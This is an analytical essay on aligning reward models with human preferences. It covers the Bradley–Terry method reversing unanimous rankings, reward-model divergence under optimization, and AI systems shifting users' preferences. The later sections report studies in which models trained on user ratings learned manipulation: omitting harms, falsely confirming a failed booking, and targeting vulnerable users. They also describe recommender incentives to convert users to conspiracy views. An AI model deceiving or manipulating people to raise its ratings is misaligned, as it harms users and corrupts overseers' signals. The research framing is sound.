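The annotators split two to one on each of the first two pairs, but all prefer the first answer in pair 3. The best-fitting linear reward gives 0.0118 per point of length and 0.0188 per point of humor. The first answer in pair 3 therefore gets a reward 0.028 lower than the second, which reverses the annotators' unanimous ranking.

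This happens partly because the annotators report which answer they prefer but not how strongly, so the first two pairs give the fitting method the same information. Without pair 3, the method would give length and humor the same weight. The answers in pair 3 are also so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the penalty, which is 0.707 per annotator on that pair, compared with 0.693 for a tie. Ranking pair 3 correctly would require giving humor more than four times the weight of length, which would fit the other two pairs worse.

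The same problem can be detected with the weighted-sum condition, without comparing any pair of answers. The fitted reward equals 0.0034 times the utility of the first two annotators minus 0.0017 times the utility of the third, so an answer's reward falls as the third annotator's utility rises if the other utilities stay the same.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains more generally why disagreement matters. If everyone agreed, the fitting method could keep scaling up all the rewards until even the closest pairs were clearly in the right order. When annotators disagree, large differences in reward incur a heavy penalty because some annotators preferred the lower-reward option. This limits the size of the weights, and the method mostly uses them to fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

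The proof by Ge and colleagues uses six answers and two groups of annotators who disagree about nearly everything. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains one incorrect but correctable value. With the Bradley–Terry method, the reversed pair is at the bottom of the fitted ranking. The top answer is the majority's favorite, so no other answer dominates it, and the reward model fails only the reversal test.

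Changing the sign of every feature of every answer, while keeping the annotators' utility functions the same, turns this into a failure of the dominance test. Each annotator's ranking reverses, but the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answer stays the same in every comparison. The fitting method therefore gives the same weights, and the fitted ranking also reverses. There is now an available answer that every annotator ranks above the one with the highest reward.

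Ge and colleagues describe a rule that uses a linear reward and avoids this failure. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous ranking, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule relies on the assumption that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear utility.

Nasipuri and colleagues dropped that assumption and measured how often reversals occur in real data. In the data they used, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. They sampled 500 topics, represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 numbers from a language model, and fitted linear rewards. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous rankings. Their own method, which penalizes the reward for each comparison it gets wrong, reversed 0.44%. Both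 figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would do on new statements.

### More flexible rewards and better data

An obvious response is to use a nonlinear reward model. According to Ge and colleagues, earlier work showed that the Bradley–Terry method respects unanimity when it can give each answer any reward. It can fail to do so when the form of the reward model restricts which combinations of rewards are possible.

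Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a moderately flexible reward can still reverse a unanimous ranking. They first allow rewards to be polynomials in the features, up to some fixed degree. For every degree, they construct comparisons by three annotators for which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a ranking that all three share, even though there are only two features and each annotator's utility is linear.

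The construction places two answers very close together. The annotators all agree on which of the two is better, but they disagree about every other pair. The remaining answers are positioned so that only one polynomial reward best fits the disputed comparisons, and it scores the worse of the two close answers higher. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more, so it takes more answers to determine it. The construction needs 4 answers for a linear reward, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

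A similar theorem holds for neural networks with one hidden layer. For any fixed width of at least two units, and with a suitable limit on the size of the network's parameters, the best-fitting network can still reverse a unanimous ranking. The number of answers in this construction grows roughly with the cube of the width.

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better comparisons could fix the problem for linear rewards. They consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between answers all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If at least two annotators have different priorities and the loss meets mild conditions, as it does in the Bradley–Terry method, the fitted reward never reverses a strict unanimous ranking, even for pairs of answers that nobody has compared.

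Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Bradley–Terry method can fail when some differences are longer than others, even if every direction is equally common. In the example with length and humor, the differences in the first two pairs are about ten times as long as the one in pair 3. If a developer rescales all three differences to length 1 before fitting, the first answer in pair 3 gets a reward 0.79 higher per unit of difference. The fitted reward is then a positive weighted sum of the annotators' utilities, so it respects unanimity on every other pair as well.

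Rescaling worked here, where the data had only three directions, but the theorem does not guarantee that it always will. A developer may also have to give some comparisons more weight, or collect new ones in directions that the data rarely cover. Lengths and directions also depend on how the features are measured, so scoring humor out of 10 instead of 100 would change which datasets count as balanced. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether the numbers that represent an answer have any natural scale for this purpose.

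### What remains open for large reward models

The impossibility theorems show that a bad dataset exists for each size of model, but they don't show how common such datasets are. A large model can fit many answers almost independently, so it might reverse few of the unanimous rankings it was trained on. Nasipuri and colleagues show an exact version of this for linear rewards, which can produce any ranking of the answers if the answers outnumber the features by at most one and aren't specially aligned. Neither point guarantees anything about answers outside the training data, which are the ones that matter when developers optimize the language model.

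Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the design behind current language models. Their theorems assume the features are fixed, but developers often adjust the whole network, including the part that produces the features. Their repair covers only linear rewards.

As more annotators take part, fewer pairs are unanimous, so a reward model can pass the reversal test largely because it has few pairs to reverse. Partly for this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results mainly to systems in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In such a system, a reversal gives the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. The practical way to test a large reward model directly is to collect pairs that all the annotators or principles rank the same way, including pairs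 held back from training, and report how many there were and how many the model reversed.

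## Measuring how far optimization moves into unranked outcomes

A proxy can pass both tests and still move people a long way among unranked options, as the retailer's high-anchor score did with the customer's spending. To measure this movement, an analyst can strengthen optimization step by step and record whether the criterion still ranks the outcome above the baseline and how much the completions differ on that outcome.

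Suppose a language app sends a learner an average of x reminders a day, where x, the intensity, can be any number from 0 to 10. When she changes the setting in the morning, she picks ten, as if maximizing u₁ = x. In the evening she picks two, as if maximizing u₂ = x − x²/4. The welfare criterion ranks one intensity above another if it scores higher on both u₁ and u₂, so these are two completions of the criterion. The developer uses u₁ as the proxy, and the baseline is no reminders.

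| Intensity | u₁ | u₂ | Compared with one reminder fewer | Compared with none | u₁ − u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Better | Better | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Better | Better | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | Unranked | Better | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.25 | Unranked | Unranked | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | −15 | Unranked | Unranked | 25 |

Both scores rise up to x = 2. Between 2 and 4, u₂ falls but stays above zero, so the criterion does not rank further increases, though it still ranks the outcome above no reminders. Above 4, it does not rank the outcome against no reminders either. An analyst who compared outcomes only with the baseline of no reminders would not notice the change until x = 4, twice the intensity at which the learner's choices stopped supporting an increase.

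Neither the reversal test nor the dominance test detects any of this. The proxy is a completion of the welfare criterion, so it cannot reverse any of the criterion's rankings. At x = 10, u₁ is at its maximum, so no other intensity dominates. One reminder fails the dominance test because it is worse than two in both frames, but every intensity from 2 to 10 passes, so the test is stricter on mild optimization than on strong.

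The result also depends on the baseline. The criterion ranks the higher of two intensities above the lower one exactly when they add up to less than 4. If the learner was already getting one reminder a day, the criterion ranks an increase above the old setting only if the new setting is below 3. If she was getting two, it leaves every increase unranked.

The last column of the table is harder to interpret. As with the snacks, only the order within each score matters, so multiplying u₂ by ten would change the gap between the scores but not what the learner does or the points where rankings disappear (2 and 4). The size of the gap is meaningful only if the analyst has a reason to put the completions on a common scale. In a comment on Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a reader suggests scaling utility functions so that they roughly agree on familiar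 cases. The two scores here already do, because both start at zero and at first rise by about 1 per reminder. On that scale the gap is x²/4, so doubling the intensity quadruples it. The analyst could also use Bernheim and Rangel's bounds in money.

Weighted averages of the two scores are also completions. If u₂, the evening score, gets weight w, the average is x − wx²/4, which is above zero only when w is less than 4/x. On this scale, the average ranks five reminders below none only if the evening score gets more than 80% of the weight. For ten reminders, the threshold is 40%.

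A real proxy usually affects many people or cases at once, so the analyst can report, for each strength of optimization, the share of cases with outcomes better than the baseline, worse than it, and unranked against it, as well as the share with too little data to tell.

### How common unranked pairs are

A simple count suggests that unranked pairs should be common. Suppose k independent criteria each rank a random pair of options, and each is equally likely to rank either option higher. Each of the other k − 1 criteria agrees with the first half the time, so they all agree with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1/2 for two criteria, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten.

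Real criteria are rarely independent. For example, almost everyone would rank a stale biscuit last. Suppose the difference between two options on each criterion is the sum of a part shared by all k criteria and a part specific to that criterion. If all these parts are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the k criteria agree on which option is better with probability 2/(k + 1). Ten criteria then agree on 18% of pairs, compared with 0.2% if the criteria were independent.

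The count also depends on drawing pairs at random, and the result can change a lot with the range of options. The learner's choices rank every pair of intensities drawn from between 0 and 2, half of the pairs drawn from between 0 and 4, and only 8% of the pairs drawn from between 0 and 10.

Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how much P* ranks in two sets of ordinary choices. The first came from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti in which 102 students chose among payment plans. Every plan paid €48 in two or three installments over nine months, but some paid more early and others more later. The students chose from every menu that could be formed from four two-installment plans, then did the same with four three-installment plans. The second set covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone.

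For 53% of the students and all of the shoppers, no single ranking without cycles could explain each person's choices. P* still left little unranked for these people.

| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that P* ranked | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of undominated options per menu | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The averages hide some variation. For 9% of the inconsistent students, P* ranked half of the pairs or fewer.

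The figure for shoppers partly reflects gaps in the data. Bouacida and Martin compared baskets that the same person had bought at different times. Someone who bought an expensive basket one month could often have afforded a cheaper one from another month, but not the other way around. In those cases, the data include no occasion when the person could have contradicted the first choice. The published figures also imply that only about half of the 58 pairs that P* left unranked for an average shopper involved conflicting choices. In the rest, the shopper never chose either basket when the other was affordable, so those pairs count as missing data.

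However, the abstract of an earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* reports that P* gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand, so the method does not automatically rank nearly everything regardless of how people choose. The high figures therefore reflect some real regularity in what people chose.

These results have two further limits as evidence about optimization. First, if the two best options on a menu are unranked against each other, both remain undominated, whereas a missing ranking between two poor options usually makes no difference. Among the inconsistent students, the unranked plans tended to be ones that beat more plans than they lost to, and optimizing a reasonably good proxy will often mean choosing among such options. Second, Bouacida and Martin warn that P* could rank fewer pairs in settings where someone manipulates the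 framing more actively, and neither of their data sets came from a setting designed to manipulate choices this way.

### Familiar cases and extreme ones

Alexander gives a reason to expect less agreement once optimization moves beyond ordinary menus. He starts by noting that the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arms, even though grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated. Similarly, Scandinavian countries rank happiest if surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank happiest if surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel.

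Either measure would probably put a millionaire with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander argues that people learn what "happiness" means from easy cases like this one, which fit several definitions equally well. Two people can therefore have slightly different concepts and not notice until someone asks them to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks moral views also agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones, and that they diverge much further. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But a utilitarian who took the theory to its limit might want to fill the universe with nervous tissue experiencing euphoria, which a religious believer would find abominable. Alexander compares moral views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a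 track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map.

Comparing the outcome with a baseline gives different results for strength and for train lines. If two kinds of strength are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, people who are four standard deviations above average on one are, on average, 3.2 above on the other. People selected for grip would be unranked against the people with the strongest arms, but nearly all of them would still beat an average person on both measures. With train lines, the best outcome on one view can be the worst on another. The same is true of the reminders, where an intensity of 10 gives the highest u₁ and the lowest u₂, so it is unranked even against sending no reminders.

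Alexander argues from examples and an analogy, so he doesn't establish how far out the split begins, or that every pair of moral views has one. But his argument is compatible with what Bouacida and Martin found, because the students chose among plans that all paid the same total and the shoppers bought ordinary groceries. Nobody had searched for options that scored extremely high on one measure. The share of pairs ranked in data like these may therefore be a poor guide to the share among heavily optimized outcomes, just as the share falls from 100% for intensities up to 2 to 8% for intensities up to 10.

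### Reward models under optimization

Developers can observe this kind of divergence in experiments with language models. They can fit several reward models, check that the reward models agree on familiar answers, and then train a language model to score highly on one of them. During training, they usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behavior. Weakening this penalty allows stronger optimization, which corresponds to increasing x.

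Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five versions of a base model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the mid-sized models for judging summaries of Reddit posts agreed with human preferences 69.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

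The reward models agreed less about the results of optimization. When two reward models built on different base models each picked the best of 16 summaries, or the best of 16 answers from a digital assistant, they disagreed more than half the time. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to write better summaries, the correlation between the reward models' rankings of its outputs fell, especially when the penalty for departing from the original model was weak.

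Later research also found large differences among newer reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten highly ranked open reward models score every possible single-token answer, at least 128,000 for each model. The top and bottom answers differed greatly between models, even between some from the same developer. The study didn't train a language model, but its search found the answers that an optimizer would choose if it could give any single-token answer.

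*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why stronger optimization magnifies differences between reward models. Let λ be the size of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. The best model under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's weight by e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ = 1 and 148 when λ = 0.2. The same factor applies when two reward models differ by a point because they represent different completions of the partial welfare ranking, so a modest disagreement about individual answers can produce two very different language models.

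A common remedy is to train on the combined score of several reward models, known as an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles outperformed single reward models but didn't prevent errors that all the members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the training data were in list form, whether or not people had preferred them. After training on an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were in list form. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

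Shared errors also make agreement within an ensemble weak evidence that a reward is right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each model's error into a shared part and an individual part. Disagreement among the models measures only the individual part. If an answer were one point worse and every model overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared part. In the paper's tests, averaging four reward models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

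### Estimation error or a gap in the criterion

The reward models in an ensemble can agree on a pair of outcomes that the welfare criterion leaves unranked, or disagree on a pair that it ranks, so their agreement is not a reliable test of whether the criterion ranks a pair.

Reward models may disagree about a pair that people would all rank the same way. Within each task, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models learned from the same kind of data and differed only because of chance in training, so their disagreements don't show that people wanted different things. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports large differences between ten reward models trained on identical data, and attributes them to factors such as limited data and chance in training. Reward models often disagree about answers unlike those in their training data, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*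 (2025) uses disagreement to detect such answers. Optimization tends to produce these answers, so it can increase disagreement even if the criterion ranks every pair.

Reward models may also give similar reward differences for a pair that the criterion leaves unranked. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% always prefer B. A criterion that requires unanimity doesn't rank the pair. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the annotators' pooled choices gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. With enough data and a flexible enough form, every reward model in the ensemble will learn almost exactly this difference.

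*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, describes the usual statistical model, which treats conflicting labels as random noise around a single, definite reward function. Under this model, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. The model cannot represent a criterion that leaves some options unranked.

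| | People rank the pair the same way | People's choices conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models agree | The criterion ranks the pair, though the models may share an error | Pooling the choices has hidden a gap |
| Reward models disagree | The disagreement is estimation error | There is a gap, perhaps with estimation error as well |

To classify a pair of answers, an analyst has to go back to the people, and can ask each of them to compare the pair several times under the same conditions and then in different frames. If a person's choices flip at random under the same conditions, they are noisy. If people consistently disagree with each other, or their choices reverse when the frame changes, the criterion does not rank the pair, unless there is evidence that someone misunderstood the options. If everyone consistently favors the same answer, the criterion ranks the pair, and any reward model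 that ranks it differently is wrong.

As a second check, the analyst can retrain the reward models on these new comparisons. More data should reduce estimation error but will not remove a real conflict between people's choices. The analyst has to look for that conflict in the choices themselves, because the retrained models may all converge on the pooled answer.

During training, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats variation among several learned value estimates as a sign of limited data, and variation among human annotations as a sign that the objective is ambiguous. Careless annotators would also increase variation among the annotations, which is another reason to repeat questions.

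*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) suggests a test that needs no new human judgments. The paper examines whether language models can tell which conditions an automated verifier can check. It argues that if the disputed conditions were ambiguous, the models should all have been uncertain about them. Instead, the models confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model would reverse its answer when the wording changed but the meaning did not. The paper concludes that the models were unreliable, although it accepts that some of the conditions are ambiguous.

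That test works best when every model is meant to predict the same judgment, but it can mislead when each model represents a different group or frame. For example, at ten reminders a day, u₁ and u₂ disagree as much as possible, yet both describe the learner's choices correctly. If rewording a question reverses the answer, that suggests a language model is unreliable, but in a person it may show that the criterion doesn't rank the options.

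Using an outside model as a judge may not settle the question either. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of their ensembles for this purpose. The correlation between the models' rankings of answers was 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A math answer is either right or wrong, so if the models disagree about whether one is correct, at least one model is wrong. On open-ended prompts, the negative correlation could come from errors, real gaps in people's preferences, or both.

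People also can't always compare options reliably, especially the long or technical answers that a heavily optimized language model may produce. If they can't tell what they are choosing between, their choices are mistakes in Bernheim's sense and should not count. The pair should be treated as missing data until someone can explain the options well enough for people to choose.

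## Checking whether optimization changes the choices behind the criterion

All the tests so far hold the record of choices fixed while someone optimizes the proxy. But if P* ranks x above y, a single choice of y over x in the welfare-relevant domain removes that ranking, no matter how often the person has chosen x. An optimizer that can cause such a choice can therefore turn a reversal into an unranked pair without changing the proxy or improving anyone's outcome.

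For example, the employer who buys the snack with the most sugar is using a proxy that reverses one of the criterion's rankings, which places crisps above stale biscuits. Suppose someone arranges the biscuits on a nice plate and the worker takes one instead of the crisps. If that choice counts, the criterion no longer ranks the two snacks, and the proxy passes the reversal test. Since new choices about a pair already on record never add a ranking, this kind of influence can only improve a proxy's result.

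### Raising the anchor

The retailer with the subscription boxes can do the same thing on a larger scale. Its customer divides a budget of 100 between y and z as if maximizing ln(y) + d ln(z). With d between 1/4 and 1, the undominated splits put 20 to 50 on z. The welfare criterion ranks spending 50 on z above spending 60, but the retailer's score is the amount spent on z, so it ranks 60 above 50.

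Suppose the retailer displays a much higher number next to z, which raises the upper limit of d from 1 to 4. At d = 4, the customer spends 100 × 4/5 = 80 on z.

| Spending on y, z | Value when d = 1/4 | Value when d = 1 | Value when d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 4.89 | 7.82 | 19.56 |
| 40, 60 | 4.71 | 7.78 | 20.07 |
| 20, 80 | 4.09 | 7.38 | 20.52 |
| 10, 90 | 3.43 | 6.80 | 20.30 |

Spending 60 on z used to be worse than spending 50 at every anchor, but it is now better at the highest anchor, so P* no longer ranks the two amounts. The undominated range grows from 20–50 to 20–80, and a box with 80 on z now passes the dominance test it used to fail.

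A smaller push would have been enough to remove the ranking of 50 above 60, since this only requires that d can exceed about 1.22. If the upper limit on d is between 1.22 and 1.5, some other split still ranks above 60. Once the limit reaches 1.5, there is an anchor at which the customer would choose 60 over every other split.

With the higher anchor, comparing new boxes with the baseline, the customer's old 80/20 split, becomes almost useless. A new box used to rank below the baseline if it put more than 80 on z, but now it does so only if it puts more than 99.87 on z. Yet the customer would still make all her old choices under the old anchors.

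### When an AI system can change how people judge it

An anchor may stop affecting choices once it disappears from the screen. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model influence that can last longer. They give a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", rather than a single true one. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world, so somebody has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use to evaluate the system.

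They call a setting normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. If a criterion ranks policies only when all those functions agree, then no policy in such a setting is optimal in Sen's sense, although several may be undominated.

In their main example, a system repeatedly decides whether to show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. With his original outlook, Bob rates a step without the content at 10 and a step with it at −100. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates a step with it at 100 and a step without it at −100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original outlook. The totals over ten steps are as follows:

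| Reward function used as the judge | Never showing the content | Always showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original one | 100 | −1,000 |
| The conspiracy theorist's | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever one Bob has at each step | 100 | 800 |

Bob's two reward functions favor opposite policies, so the setting is normatively ambiguous. But a system that maximizes reward as Bob feels it at each moment will influence him by showing the content whenever there are at least three steps. Over H steps, showing it gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200, while never showing it gives 10H. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

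A larger initial loss of reward from influence only delays this result. If the first exposure reduced reward by a million instead of 100, always showing the content would still earn more in total after a little over 11,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite, deterministic settings with two reward functions, where one action permanently switches the person from the old function to the new one. Suppose the best average reward per step after the switch, measured by the new function, is higher than the best without switching, measured by the old one. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximizes reward as measured by the person's current function at each step makes the switch.

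Planning less far ahead removes the incentive for influence that takes a long time to pay off, but it isn't a reliable fix because it also leaves out long-term costs. For instance, clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that ignores later effects may choose it when one that plans further ahead would not.

The calculation for Bob compares his ratings before and after the change on a common scale, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are contested. If the conspiracy theorist's payoffs were 1 and −1 instead of 100 and −100, he would make the same choices, but the system would never gain by converting him. It would still be unclear which of the two reward functions the system should follow, because they would still favor opposite policies.

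Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences works if he still has his original outlook when developers learn his reward function. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he lost interest, the system would gain by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his reward function later may not help, since the content will have kept his views the same.

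Optimizing for people's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including a rule to act only on unambiguous improvements, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

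P*'s ranking of Bob's options depends on which of his choices are in the welfare-relevant domain. If the domain includes only his original choices, P* ranks a feed without conspiracy content above a feed with it. If it also includes his choices of that content after he has converted, P* ranks neither feed above the other. In that case, a system that maximizes his reported satisfaction also produces the choices that remove the ranking against the conspiracy feed.

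### Evidence that AI systems change what people think

Bob is a made-up example, and an incentive to influence people doesn't guarantee that a system will find a way to do it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether training could produce such behavior. The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

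In a therapy setting where only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the training also taught a model to give it to those users and behave normally with the others. A criterion that requires a whole group to agree is especially vulnerable to this, because changing one member's choices removes the ranking for the whole group.

Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models, and they call the setup with undecided users unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can reward manipulation, but it provides little evidence about how easily real people change.

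Experiments with real people have found large effects from single conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the case of Bob, asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot.

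A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told it to argue for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when they told it to argue against it. The standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more collaborative, when it promoted the theory. A developer who used those ratings as a proxy would have preferred the misleading chatbot.

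The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. After 3,160 people had used the chatbot for four weeks, they were randomly assigned to different versions of it. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other versions behaved normally, but some of their users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

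The covert version shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a specific policy, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the small covert effect is that the subject rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the people with the covert version never encountered the subject. Low exposure explains only part of the small effect, since adjusting for who received a persuasive conversation raised the estimate only to 0.068. Users were also somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

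This suggests that many rankings would remain after covert persuasion of this kind. But the chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction, and nobody had trained it to be more persuasive. P* depends on whether any particular person's choice has reversed, which an average doesn't show. The 95% confidence interval for the yes-or-no question ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so we can't tell from the study whether the covert version changed any answers to it.

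Social media feeds can have more lasting effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, though Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on party loyalty. According to a summary by Nature Asia, switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on users' views. This is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Removing an optimizer therefore may not restore the choices people would have made without it.

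People may also change just from using a system repeatedly. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions used personal information about the participant. Repeated use did more than personalization to change how close people felt to the system and how useful they found it. The conversations could also affect people's willingness to seek advice from other humans.

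These results vary too much for an analyst to assume either that a system doesn't affect people's choices or that it changes them a lot. The analyst can check directly by keeping a random group of people away from the system and later offering everyone the same menus in the same frames. Suppose 90% of the retailer's customers always chose 50 over 60 before the new anchor appeared. Six months later, 88% of the customers who never saw the anchor always choose 50 over 60, compared with only 60% of those who saw it. The anchor has probably removed the ranking for about 28% of the people who saw it. Without the comparison group, the analyst could not separate the retailer's influence from ordinary changes of taste.

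### Protecting the welfare-relevant domain

The simplest safeguard is to fix the domain before optimization starts. If the retailer's analyst had first limited it to choices made with d between 1/4 and 1, spending 60 on z would have stayed dominated whatever the customer picked later.

A criterion based only on early choices can't take account of anything people learn afterwards, and it includes no evidence about options that didn't exist at the time. If the early choices were the result of influence, fixing the domain preserves the effects of that influence, as it would for Bob if he started as a conspiracy theorist. The analyst can add later choices by people the system never reached, which would reflect new options and ordinary changes of taste. This resembles one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider, which judges outcomes by the preferences people would have developed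 without the system. They point out that using this objective means giving up on helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone.

Another safeguard is to prune choices that people made because they misunderstood the options. This would remove the approval of the users with the false booking confirmation, which rested on a mistake. A natural test for beliefs that come from false claims is to correct the claims and ask again. When Costello and colleagues did this, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction was another conversation with a persuasive AI system, and it did more than undo the first one. A neutral statement of the facts would better show what someone would choose without the misunderstanding.

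Excluding mistaken choices also misses influence that involves no false statement. When Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. A selection of true facts can leave people with a false impression, and checking each statement separately won't reveal that. The retailer's anchor may not mislead the customer about anything. Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out situations that "confuse or manipulate" people, but their detailed standard deals with misunderstanding, so it doesn't test whether an informed person was manipulated.

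The analyst can deal with some of these cases by recording who set the anchor, default or wording for each choice, and when it changed. The analyst can then construct P* with and without the choices made under frames the optimizer controls. For the retailer's customer, the undominated range is 20–80 with those choices and 20–50 without them. The difference shows how much the proxy's result depends on choices the retailer helped to produce.

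Keeping such a record takes work, and the optimizer's owner may be the only one with the data. If people do nearly all their shopping or reading through the system, leaving out every choice made under a controlled frame could remove most of the evidence. The record can also miss lasting effects. An X user who reads a chronological feed is outside the algorithm's direct control but may still be reading accounts it recommended months earlier.

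### Changes of preference that are improvements

Someone could object that all these safeguards treat influence as a distortion, when people often want to be influenced. Teaching and therapy would be pointless if they didn't change people's preferences. A criterion that ignored every choice a student made after a music course couldn't measure what the student gained from the course.

Carroll and colleagues show that this objection is hard to answer using choices alone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same payoffs as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy content. Many people would approve of the nudge but disapprove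 of what happens to Bob, so no rule based only on the payoffs can match their judgment in both cases.

Bob and Diana both object to the change beforehand and endorse it once it has happened, so asking them at either time doesn't separate the two cases. If Diana had decided on an earlier day that she wanted the nudges, that decision would be one more choice, with no special authority over the others.

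Facts about the world sometimes help determine which choices should count. Costello and colleagues' fact-checking classified 91% of their participants' conspiracy theories as false, so there is good reason to treat a choice based on one of those false theories as a mistake and a choice made after an accurate correction as better informed. The same standard can justify updating a fixed domain. If a customer learns that z contains an ingredient she is allergic to, her earlier purchases of z no longer count, and her new choices can replace them. The analyst should apply the standard equally to changes that raise or lower the proxy.

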